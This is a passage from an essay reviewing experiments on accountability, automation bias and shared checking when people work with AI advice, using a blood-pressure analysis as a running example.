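Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made practically no difference. This result is more informative than the recruiter experiment's, because the confidence interval excludes a benefit of more than about one case in ten. The simplest explanation is that doctors assume they are responsible unless someone tells them otherwise. Liu and Wu point out that current arrangements often place most of the liability on the individual clinician, so the doctors may already have believed what they were told. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the doctors felt, so they could not test this explanation.

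The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group, and Liu and Wu conclude that a prompt at the moment of conflict may support verification better than a statement made beforehand. But every group with a statement, including the doctors with full responsibility, also saw its own reminder during each case, so the wording of the reminders may have mattered as much as their timing.

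It is also uncertain whether the doctors verified more. Liu and Wu recorded diagnoses and revisions, but not whether doctors searched for further evidence, and they did not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Doctors who received the reminders revised their diagnoses more often than the control group. If most of the AI's advice was good, which is likely for a model of that kind on examination questions, some of the improvement may have come from accepting correct advice that other doctors rejected. This can't fully explain the improvement, because doctors with equal responsibility also revised more often, and their final diagnoses were if anything worse. The reminders seem to have helped doctors choose when to follow the AI's advice, which is valuable but different from catching its errors.

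Even so, disagreement seems a good time to intervene. In a later experiment that Mosier describes, pilots who met conflicting information took longer over their diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more often, although time pressure made their search less thorough. Professionals seem to check once they notice that something doesn't fit. Telling them that they are responsible gives them a motive to check but doesn't alert them to the conflict.

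The doctors had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, so they could hardly miss the conflict. Our blood-pressure researcher has no analysis of her own to compare with the AI system's. She could get some of the same benefit by writing down beforehand the average she expects for each group. If she expects about 130 for the night workers and the system reports 147, looking into the difference would lead her fairly directly to the 999s.

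### Blame, monitoring and penalties

None of these experiments shows which part of being accountable might make someone check. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026), a registered trial, may help identify it. Participants forecast product demand from two numerical features, most of them with the help of an AI tool. Some learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others that a separate analytics team is responsible for monitoring and correcting it. The researchers also vary what participants learn about the tool's development and reliability. A second experiment divides accountability into who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output.

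Each experiment is planned to have about 400 participants, or about 80 per group, which should make it considerably more sensitive than the recruiter study. The trial is due to run until December 2027 and has no published results yet.

Its main measure is the weight that people place on advice, meaning how far they move from their first forecast toward the AI's:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI forecast − first forecast)

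If a participant first forecasts 100 units, sees the AI forecast 140 and settles on 130, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. A lower weight among people held responsible for the tool's errors would mean that they rely on it less, but not necessarily that they check it, because someone who distrusts an AI can ignore good and bad advice alike. The trial also measures forecast accuracy, which should help to distinguish checking from distrust. People who check should move toward the AI's forecast when it is right and keep their own when it is wrong, so their accuracy should improve.

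*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a trial registered by researchers at Clemson University, tests the effect of consequences when participants aren't accountable to another person. Participants count objects in CAPTCHA-style puzzles, with and without an AI's recommendation, and lose money for inaccurate answers. The registry listed the trial as ongoing in September 2026.

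Higher stakes may not be enough, because they can also give people a reason to avoid information. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with access to an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations appeared purely financial, and Chan interprets it as wilful ignorance. A researcher whose next grant depends on a positive finding has a similar reason to read the AI system's summary without opening the data file.

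## Forecasters judged on their method or on their results

The students in the flight simulator were held accountable for their accuracy, while the recruiters expected questions about their reasoning. Anyone writing an accountability rule has to choose one of these approaches or combine them. The longest experiment on this choice ran for ten months and had participants forecast world events without an automated aid. The researchers judged some participants on their method and others on their results.

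### Ten months of forecasts

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a forecasting tournament held in 2014 and 2015 and sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The 1,850 participants gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They could revise a forecast until its question closed. Nearly all of them had a degree, and about two in five had taken part the year before. A third worked alone and the rest worked in teams.

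Everyone first took a 90-minute course that taught them, among other things, to check how often similar events had happened before and to review their mistakes. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. Forecasters in the results group were told that only accuracy counted, however they achieved it, and received a score whenever a question closed, about three times a month. Those in the method group were judged only on how they made their forecasts and received a monthly score from 0 to 100. In the combined group, accuracy and method counted equally.

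Half of the method score came from counting activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments: how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they put in their written justifications, how many news stories they opened and how many comments they marked as especially useful. The forecasters knew roughly how this worked but not exactly what the researchers counted. For the other half, about eleven trained forecasters from outside the experiment rated how useful each comment was and how well it applied the course.

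Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, her score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| | Results group | Combined group | Method group |
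|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts (lower is better) | 0.277 | 0.297 | 0.330 |
| Readings of a comment that led the reader to change a forecast | 8.2% | 9.9% | 10.6% |
| Participants who stayed in the tournament | 85% | 81% | 80% |

A forecaster who gave 63% to the outcome that occurred would score about 0.277, and one who gave 59% would score about 0.330. This modest but real difference is between the groups' averaged forecasts, and averaging cancels out many individual mistakes. Among individual forecasters, the results group had only a small advantage, which was not significant on a second measure of accuracy. The individual comparison is more relevant to a researcher who signs for her analysis alone.

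Individuals in the method group were about as accurate as those in the results group on early questions and fell behind only on later ones. Chang and colleagues had expected the method group to lead at first, because its members would keep to guidelines that were known to work. They explain the later gap by suggesting that people judged on results could experiment and abandon a guideline that was not helping, while people judged on method were safer following it.

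Feedback may explain the gap just as well. The method group learned how events turned out but did not see detailed accuracy scores until the tournament ended, while the results group saw theirs several times a month. More frequent and more precise feedback gives forecasters a better chance of improving their accuracy, whether they are judged on method or results. Chang and colleagues accept that faster feedback could give outcome accountability an unfair advantage.

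In a separate comparison, forecasters who were not accountable at all scored 0.411, while forecasters on the same platform who answered for their results scored 0.282. This difference is the largest in the study and the hardest to interpret. According to the methods section, forecasters were randomly assigned to these two groups, but according to the results section, assignment to the unaccountable group was not random. The unaccountable forecasters also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably did not matter much, because an untrained group judged on results in the main tournament scored 0.269, but the lack of feedback might have mattered a great deal.

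Across all three groups in the main experiment, forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate. The method group had the strongest reason to use them but was the least accurate. As with the pilots, this may be because some people are more careful than others. A careful forecaster may include many links because she has read many articles. If the researchers reward links, other people can add them without reading any more carefully.

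The method group's comments persuaded the most readers. Chang and colleagues showed the comments to other forecasters and recorded whether they then changed their own forecasts. These changes improved accuracy 85% of the time, regardless of which group the writer belonged to. People who expect others to judge their reasoning seem to write it down in a form that others can use. The combined group came close to the best group on both accuracy and persuasion.

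### Why laboratory experiments had favoured method

Most researchers had previously preferred process accountability, for reasons Patil and colleagues review. Differences between the tasks explain some of the disagreement. In a typical laboratory experiment, good procedures lead fairly reliably to good answers, and participants make judgements for an hour with little chance to learn from their mistakes. In the tournament, chance played a large part, conditions changed, and forecasters had ten months to adjust.

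Even in the laboratory, the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, report three experiments in which people combined several pieces of information into one judgement. Process accountability consistently led to better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, but not in complex ones, where the pieces of information had to be interpreted together. The title of a later paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, states a negative result without limiting it to complex tasks.

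The accountability also differed in that the tournament's method group, unlike most laboratory participants, knew which procedures its evaluators approved of. Its members could do what the course had taught them, so they had less need to imagine what a critic might object to.

An AI-assisted analysis contains both kinds of task. Checking for impossible values and comparing birth dates before deleting duplicates are simple procedures that nearly always help, so it makes sense to judge a researcher on whether she followed them. Deciding whether to adjust the blood-pressure comparison for body weight is more like forecasting. A fixed procedure may be wrong for a particular case, and a researcher judged on following it has little reason to notice.

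None of this directly concerns automation bias, since the forecasters had no machine advice to accept or reject. Chang and colleagues cite a 1999 flight-simulator study by Skitka's group as evidence that outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising, but that study was the baseline experiment and did not vary accountability. The group's later experiment is more relevant because it tested accountability for accuracy, which is closer to outcome accountability than to process accountability.

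### Paying people to catch a chatbot's mistakes

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested the effect of rewarding people for correct results when their advice came from a chatbot. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents.

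For six of the seven puzzles, participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted it followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time.

In their third experiment, they tried to reduce this among 450 people recruited online. A randomly chosen group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others received neither bonuses nor feedback.

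| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong advice, if they consulted it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected its correct advice, if they consulted it | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved puzzles on which the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The bonus and feedback made participants better at telling the chatbot's good advice from bad, which is what a rule about accountability should achieve. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected more of its good advice as well as its bad advice, but they rejected less of the good advice.

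People given the bonus and feedback still followed most of the wrong advice. They also improved by 22 percentage points on the puzzle without a chatbot, so much of the benefit may have come from trying harder at everything. Someone who works out that the ball costs 5 cents can see that the chatbot is wrong without setting out to check it. A faulty chatbot still lowered the share of solved puzzles by 12 points among people without the bonus and feedback, and by 19 points among people with them.

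Shaw and Nave did not test the bonus and the feedback separately. The feedback could account for most of the combined effect, because participants who followed the chatbot to a wrong answer immediately learned that it makes mistakes. Participants without feedback could finish all seven puzzles without finding this out. Our researcher is in their position, since she gets no message that the AI system has misread the 999s.

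Another set of experiments gives some idea of the effect of financial incentives without feedback. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and lost nothing for saying they did not know. The procedure did not include feedback on whether an answer was right.

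In the experiment that reminded 843 people of the stakes before every question, those with access to the AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, and on 5.3 when it was not. Money raised their share of correct answers from 11% to 16%, and their share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8%. People without the AI got more than a quarter of the answers right and, with money at stake, said "I don't know" 41% of the time. At these rates, a paid participant with the AI would lose more than 35 cents over six questions, while someone who answered "I don't know" every time would lose nothing.

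So money alone reduced reliance on bad advice only slightly. The comparison with Shaw and Nave's experiment is loose, because the bonuses were different and effort helps more with a puzzle than with a half-remembered film. Marcoccia and colleagues liken their result to the effect of accountability in Skitka's simulator, but they did not record whether anyone checked the advice elsewhere, so some participants may have trusted their own memory more.

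In both sets of experiments, participants had only a few cents at stake and did not have to justify their answers to anyone. Reputation may be a stronger motive for a scientist. But the participants knew that every answer would count, and scientists rarely have reason to think that about their own work.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Having to justify a decision can also make people rely on a machine more. In an accounting study, *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 online workers to imagine that they owned a house and to estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, while others had to report it on a business loan application that a lender would review. Each participant then received a second opinion, from either an estate agent or an algorithm on a property website, which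 was always 6% lower than their own estimate.

Aghazadeh and colleagues measured how much weight participants gave the advice, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). They told half the participants that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate.

| Weight on the advice | Deciding whether to sell | Reporting to a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, accuracy not stated | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Estate agent, accuracy not stated | 0.58 | 0.58 |
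| Algorithm, 90% accurate | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, 90% accurate | 0.67 | 0.79 |

When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, reporting to a lender made them rely considerably more on the algorithm but no more on the estate agent. The agent's figure was equally low, so participants probably weren't just seeking a cautious figure for the loan application. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who expect scrutiny want to appear objective and regard an algorithm as less biased than a person.

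Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this result, so it needs confirmation. They tried to explain it in a follow-up experiment, in which 101 people preparing a loan application chose between the two advisers. Of those told to be objective, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% of those told to be accurate. The difference fits the explanation but would not be significant on a conventional two-sided test. The scrutiny was also mild. On a seven-point scale, people reporting to the lender rated their concern about justifying the advice at 3.82, and people deciding whether to sell rated theirs at 3.44.

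The experiment also had no correct value for the house, so greater reliance on the algorithm was not necessarily a mistake. But it does show that making people accountable can push them toward an algorithm's advice. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, observed something similar in a simulated meeting that involved no algorithm. Accountable staff from advertising agencies did not always emphasise the most accurate information, and sometimes preferred information acceptable to the people they answered to.

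The choice a researcher finds easiest to defend depends on her audience. If her colleagues think the AI system is more objective than she is, she will feel safer reporting its result than overruling it with her own judgement about which rows to delete. But if they expect to see the raw data, relying on the system without looking at the data herself is riskier.

### When the right answer comes late or never

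The forecasters learned within months whether North Korea had tested a missile. A scientist may wait years to learn whether her analysis was right, or never find out. Suppose another team studies night workers five years from now and finds that blood pressure rises by 2 points, where our researcher reported 17. She can reply that the other team studied different workers or measured them at a different time of day, and she may believe it. If the 300 wrongly deleted rows shifted her result by only half a point, no later study would detect the error.

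Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament may have been especially suitable for learning from outcomes because it had more than 130 questions, all with clear answers. They leave open whether outcome accountability would work as well with less feedback. A researcher who publishes three analyses a year and hears a decade later how one of them turned out has almost no feedback to learn from.

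Judging people by outcomes can also reward the wrong behaviour. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two ways of judging whether someone relied on an AI appropriately. One is based on whether the AI's advice turned out to be correct, the other on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. The paper criticises the first because it depends on how a particular case happens to turn out. If the clinics' file had contained no 999s, our researcher would have published a correct result without checking anything, and she would have received full credit under an outcome rule.

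A journal can judge her method immediately, but only if she has kept a record of it. Her memory isn't enough, because people can misremember what they saw, like the pilots who remembered warning signs that had never appeared. She would need to keep the original file, her instructions to the AI system, the code it wrote and a note, made at the time, of what she compared with what. A statistician could then rerun the code and find the 999s in an afternoon, without waiting for another study of night workers.

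If the journal only counts the checks in her record, however, she can log more checks without looking harder, much as a forecaster could add links. The other half of the tournament's method score is a better model because it depended on whether other people found the work useful. A journal could ask a colleague to reproduce the result from the record alone, which takes time but is much harder to fake than a list of completed checks.

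A research group could also learn outcomes sooner by planting errors. Skitka's team and Shaw and Nave did this, so they knew which advice was wrong. A colleague could put a few impossible readings into a copy of the blood-pressure file before the AI system analyses it, then see whether the person who signs for the analysis finds them. That person would know the result within days, though only for the kinds of error her colleague planted.

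## Sharing a task with a colleague, a robot or an AI system

The person who signs for an analysis has often shared the work. An AI system may have cleaned the file first, and a colleague may have looked through it too. People can put less effort into a task when they share it, an effect called social loafing, so a second checker may add little or even do harm. Experimenters have tested whether the same effect occurs when the partner is a robot or an AI system.

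### Students who off-loaded responsibility

Some of the earliest evidence comes from the flight simulator. After the baseline experiment, Skitka asked the students who had used the automated aid how far it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and for the waypoints on the map. Students who agreed more strongly missed more of the events that the aid failed to announce (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more of its wrong instructions (0.66). These correlations are substantial but imprecise, because they come from only 39 students. The first could plausibly be anything from 0.14 to 0.66.

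The students' answers are also hard to interpret. Believing that the aid made one's responses more accurate correlated with errors almost as strongly (0.44 and 0.59), so the answers about off-loading responsibility may largely reflect trust in the aid. The students also answered after their flights. A student who had spent an hour pressing whichever button the aid named could truthfully agree that it had taken over some of her responsibility, even if that feeling had not caused her errors.

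### A second person at the controls

If students hand responsibility to a machine, they may also hand it to a colleague, though a second person might notice what the first one misses. Skitka cites older experiments in which people worked better around others. She also cites one by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

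Skitka recruited 144 students for the simulator, 48 of whom flew alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and also worked on multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

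The students also received one of three kinds of training. The experimenters told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and told another group that they had to. A third group also had to verify, and the experimenters first explained to them what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

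On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person, an order to verify and the "Verify" prompt made no significant difference to either number. The explanation of the errors reduced only the number of wrong instructions followed. Crews who had received it followed 2.59, compared with 3.31 among those who had only the order to verify and 3.84 among those who knew that they could verify. It did not reduce missed events, perhaps because there was no instruction to remind people of the warning when the aid was silent.

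The benefit of the explanation is less certain than Skitka's report suggests. The F statistic measures how much the three groups differ relative to the variation within them. The report gives it as 12.80, but the averages and standard deviations in the same report imply about 3.8. The 12.80 is probably a mistake, because it is close to an intermediate figure in the calculation. The lower value is still significant, but only the difference between the averages of 2.59 and 3.84 is clear. The difference between 2.59 and 3.31 could be due to chance, so explaining the errors may not work much better than ordering people to verify.

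The lack of any benefit from a second person is more surprising. If two students had watched independently and each had missed the usual 31% of unannounced events, a pair would have missed about 10%, or 0.6 events instead of 1.85. An improvement that large would almost certainly have shown up. A second person may still help, since a smaller improvement might not have shown up and the co-pilots also had multiplication to do.

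The error counts also aren't proof that anyone loafed. Both students may have watched carefully but missed the same events, and a co-pilot who spotted a wrong instruction still had to speak up before the pilot pressed the button. The experimenters also didn't ask anyone to justify their performance, so it is possible that accountability would have made the pairs more effective.

The published version, Skitka's *Automation bias and errors* (2000), also covers a companion study of professional pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center. Automation bias persisted in their crews too, but all the pilots flew in pairs, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse alone.

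### When two checkers are worse than one

Suppose an AI system has made 100 errors in a large data file, and a researcher who checks it alone misses 40 of them. If an equally good colleague also checks the file independently, only the errors both miss will remain, which is 0.40 × 0.40, or 16%. But if each relaxes because the other is checking too, and misses 65%, together they miss 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%. The pair then does slightly worse than one careful person, while using two people's time.

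| | Each checker misses | Errors that survive, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 40% | 40 |
| Two people, independent and equally careful | 40% | 16 |
| Two people, less careful because they share the task | 65% | 42 |
| Two careful people with the same blind spot | 40% | 28 |
| Two people, each responsible for half the file | 40% | 40 |

The blind spot in the fourth row consists of 25 errors that neither person's training prepares them to notice. Each person also misses a fifth of the other 75, so each misses 40 in all. Together they miss 28, made up of the 25 in the blind spot and three others. A second checker can therefore help less than expected even if neither person loafs, and asking both to feel more responsible would not uncover those 25 errors.

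A pair misses more errors than one person checking alone when each partner's miss rate exceeds the square root of the solo rate. That threshold is 63% for someone who misses 40% alone, and 32% for someone who misses 10%, which is more than three times the solo rate. Good checkers therefore have to become much more careless before adding a second person does harm.

People relax when they follow a reliable colleague. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, describe an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first made hardly any mistakes checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who checked alone.

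Cymek and colleagues also review what encourages loafing. People loaf more when nobody can identify or evaluate their individual contribution, when a partner performs well, and when the partner's work duplicates their own. Named responsibility for a stated part of the work should help with unidentified contributions and duplicated work. If our blood-pressure researcher is responsible for the readings and a colleague for the patient numbers, each knows that nobody else will catch what she misses. In the example, the two miss about as many errors as the loafing pair, but with half the work.

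Two full checks could do much better if they stay independent. Each person could check the original file and list what she found before seeing the other's list. Anyone comparing the lists could then identify each person's contribution, and the file would still get a second check.

### Checking after a robot

Cymek and colleagues then replaced the first checker with Panda, an industrial robot arm. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took.

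Twenty-two of the students worked alone. The other 20 believed that Panda had already inspected the boards, and they saw a red mark around each defect it had supposedly found. Panda's inspection was simulated, and the experimenters had chosen the marks. Every defect had a mark in the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter, five of the 24 defects had none.

Students who worked alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and students who worked after the robot found 3.30. But both groups uncovered about nine tenths of each board and took equally long. They also gave similar answers when asked how hard they had tried and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suspect that students in the robot group kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. This resembles the "looking-but-not-seeing" in the prescribing study.

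If that is right, a record of a researcher's checking may not show whether she checked well. A log of the files she opened and the minutes she spent on them would look the same whether or not she was paying attention.

The result is fragile, though. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.07. The students who worked alone had spent an hour finding defects for themselves, whereas those who worked with the robot had seen every defect marked until the last quarter, so they may have been out of practice more than inattentive. Cymek and colleagues also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, so people who liked the idea of working with a robot may have chosen that condition.

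Even with some loafing, the team would have found more defects than a person alone. Panda's marks covered 91 of the 96 defects. If students left those marks in place and found 3.3 of the other five, fewer than two defects per session went undetected. Students working alone missed about a fifth of all defects, or 19 per session. Had the students with the robot been as thorough as those without it, fewer than one defect would have gone undetected. The lapse in attention therefore doubled the number of missed defects, though that number was still small. A researcher who relies on a very accurate AI system may likewise have fewer errors overall but be less likely to catch each one that remains.

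Other studies have found little loafing with machines. In an earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, people filled gift bags with cotton balls alone, with a human partner or with a robot. Those with the robot tended to report the least effort, but they filled as many bags and made no more mistakes. Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026), in *Generative AI as a Teammate*, gave seven groups of four people a chatbot for a brainstorming task. Some participants left the work to it, but most used it to extend their own ideas. The researchers conclude that AI does not inherently increase loafing, though seven groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Neither brainstorming nor filling bags involves catching a partner's errors. *Idle Minds* (2025) reports that the effect of AI on loafing varies with how present the AI seems to people and how much they trust their own knowledge.

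### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A person may also check less because checking is no longer worth the effort. Dell'Acqua (2022) presents a simple model of this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter can accept an AI's assessment of a candidate or spend effort examining the application herself, which in the model always gives the right answer. She examines it only when the risk of being wrong outweighs the effort.

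Suppose she would accept up to a 10% risk of error to avoid examining an application. If the AI leaves her 80% sure about a candidate, she examines the application and gets it right. If a better AI leaves her 92% sure, she accepts its answer and is wrong 8% of the time. The better AI has made her decisions worse, although she has behaved rationally. By the same reasoning, accountability could restore the check. If having to explain a mistake makes it twice as bad for her, she will weigh the 8% risk as if it were 16%, and examining the application will be worthwhile again.

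Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters. He paid them their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' mathematics, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised with feedback. The results come from the final 32 applications, which they judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

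| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The recruiters with the 75% AI were only one percentage point more accurate than those with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). They also did better on a second measure, which took account of how confident they were in each decision, but only by about 0.2 points on a 1-to-10 scale, a borderline significant difference. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless presents this as a clear win for the recruiters with the 75% AI.

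The difference in time is much more convincing. Recruiters with the 75% AI took 60% longer over each application than those with the 85% AI, who took about as long as recruiters with no AI. The gap arose more because recruiters slowed down with the worse AI than because they put in less effort with the better one. This isn't social loafing in the usual sense, because recruiters with an AI didn't clearly work less than those without one.

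*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) draws almost the opposite lesson from the same figures. The 85% AI would have scored 85% alone, but the recruiters lowered that to 74%. They overruled it in about 26 of every 100 cases, although it was wrong in only 15, so at least 11 of their interventions replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Collins would remove the recruiters from the process for a simple prediction like this. He also notes that the instructions described the two AIs in different words as well as with different numbers. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

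More checking might not have helped the recruiters. A CV gives only hints about someone's score on a mathematics test, so reading it for another ten seconds may not reveal that the AI is wrong. Our researcher is in a similar position when she decides whether to adjust for body weight, and a strong sense of duty might lead her to overrule a system that was right.

Dell'Acqua also asked the recruiters whether they had felt personally responsible for their decisions, but his paper does not report their answers. The extra time therefore shows that they responded to the quality of the AI, but not whether feeling responsible contributed to that response.

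### Feeling less in control

*The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes two online experiments in which Le, Burke and Bayliss, three psychologists at the University of East Anglia, measured people's feelings more directly. A shape grew on the screen, and participants had to press a key to stop it before it turned red and they lost a large number of points. Sometimes they played alone, and sometimes with "Bobby", a smiling digital face that could also stop the shape but did so only when it had grown dangerously large.

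The 123 people in the first experiment rated their control over the outcome lower with Bobby than alone. The second experiment, with 102 new participants, produced the same result. It also included rounds in which Bobby could watch but not act, and in those rounds people felt as much in control as they did alone. The drop therefore depended on the partner's ability to act and not merely on the face on the screen.

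An indirect measure changed in the opposite direction. People usually perceive the time between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is, and psychologists treat a stronger illusion as a sign that people connect the two more closely. The illusion grew stronger when Bobby could act. Le and her colleagues suggest that people unconsciously keep better track of their own actions when someone else might have caused the outcome.

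Participants may have been right to report less control, because Bobby really could stop the shape. Control is also different from responsibility, since people can expect to answer for work they had little control over. And these participants had no advice to check, so the experiments can't show whether a weaker feeling of control leads to more errors.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers had tampered with the AI's data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to its right one 0.6 times. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI followed its wrong advice more often (a correlation of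 0.32).

About half the participants also saw an explanation of which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. Matschak and colleagues argue that such explanations can backfire because they make the AI seem more transparent, which leads people to attribute more responsibility to it and then accept more of its mistakes.

Only the first of these steps rests on random assignment. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent, but they attributed hardly more responsibility to it than other people did and followed its wrong advice hardly more often. Both correlations were about 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 participants, so the idea that explanations shift responsibility to the AI is plausible but unproven. Participants also answered the questionnaire after making their judgements, so, as with the students in the simulator, some may have called the AI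 responsible because they had already followed it.

Liu and Wu avoided this problem by assigning responsibility at random. If anything, the doctors who shared responsibility did worse, which fits the idea that sharing it weakens judgement, though the groups were small. Matschak and colleagues propose reminding users that the final decision is theirs, but they have not tested this, and a similar statement did little to help Liu and Wu's doctors.

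### Who takes the blame and the credit

Effort, felt responsibility and blame can each change without the others, though they are easy to confuse. Our researcher might spend a whole afternoon on the file and still regard the data cleaning as the AI system's job. She might feel entirely responsible and still miss the 999s, as some of the students beside the robot may have missed the defects. She might also accept all the blame a year later for a mistake that didn't worry her at the time.

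*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of blame with 1,801 online participants. Everyone read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or assigning wrong file numbers, but did not indicate which member had caused it. Some participants imagined that they were on the team, and others judged an employee. They divided responsibility between the two members on a slider, where 100 meant that they or the employee bore all of it.

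| Person judged, and the team's mistake | Partner was a colleague | Partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself, discriminatory lending (first study) | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| An employee, falsified financial information | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| An employee, wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Oneself, loans that clients could not afford | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Oneself, discriminatory lending (fourth study) | 45.3 | 55.6 |
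| An employee, discriminatory lending | 55.1 | 64.1 |

In every comparison, people put more responsibility on the human whose partner was an AI, even when they were that human. They assigned less responsibility to themselves than to someone else, by about nine points in the fourth study, but the effect remained. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect partly to perceived autonomy. People saw the AI as less free to choose what it did, and in the second study this statistically accounted for about five points of the 12-point difference between the two kinds of team.

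This is compatible with the experiments in which people felt less in control beside Bobby. Those participants rated their control just after acting, whereas the people who read about the bank were deciding who should answer for a mistake that had already been discovered. Someone can rely on a partner during the work and still recognise afterwards that the partner can't be held accountable.

A rule that names a human as responsible for AI-assisted work would therefore match what many people already believe. This should make the rule easier to accept, but they may learn little from it. The bank scenarios involved no real work, so they can't show whether people who expect to take the blame check more carefully. Some homeowners in the study by Aghazadeh and colleagues responded to scrutiny by relying more on an algorithm.

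People may divide credit differently from blame. All the bank teams had failed, so their results do not show whether people who accept most of the responsibility for a joint failure would claim most of the credit for a joint success or share it. None of the experiments described above varied how people divided credit with an AI system and then measured their checking, so they do not show that sharing credit reduces checking.

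If our researcher plans to write that an AI system cleaned the data, she may come to see the cleaning as something she need not examine. Or she may realise that a sceptical reader will start with that step, and examine it first herself. An experimenter could test whether the wording makes a difference by giving researchers a file with planted errors and having them draft the credit statement before checking the file. Half of them, chosen at random, would name the AI system as a contributor, and half would name only themselves. The experimenter would then compare how many planted errors each group found.

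## Signed peer reviews and signed declarations

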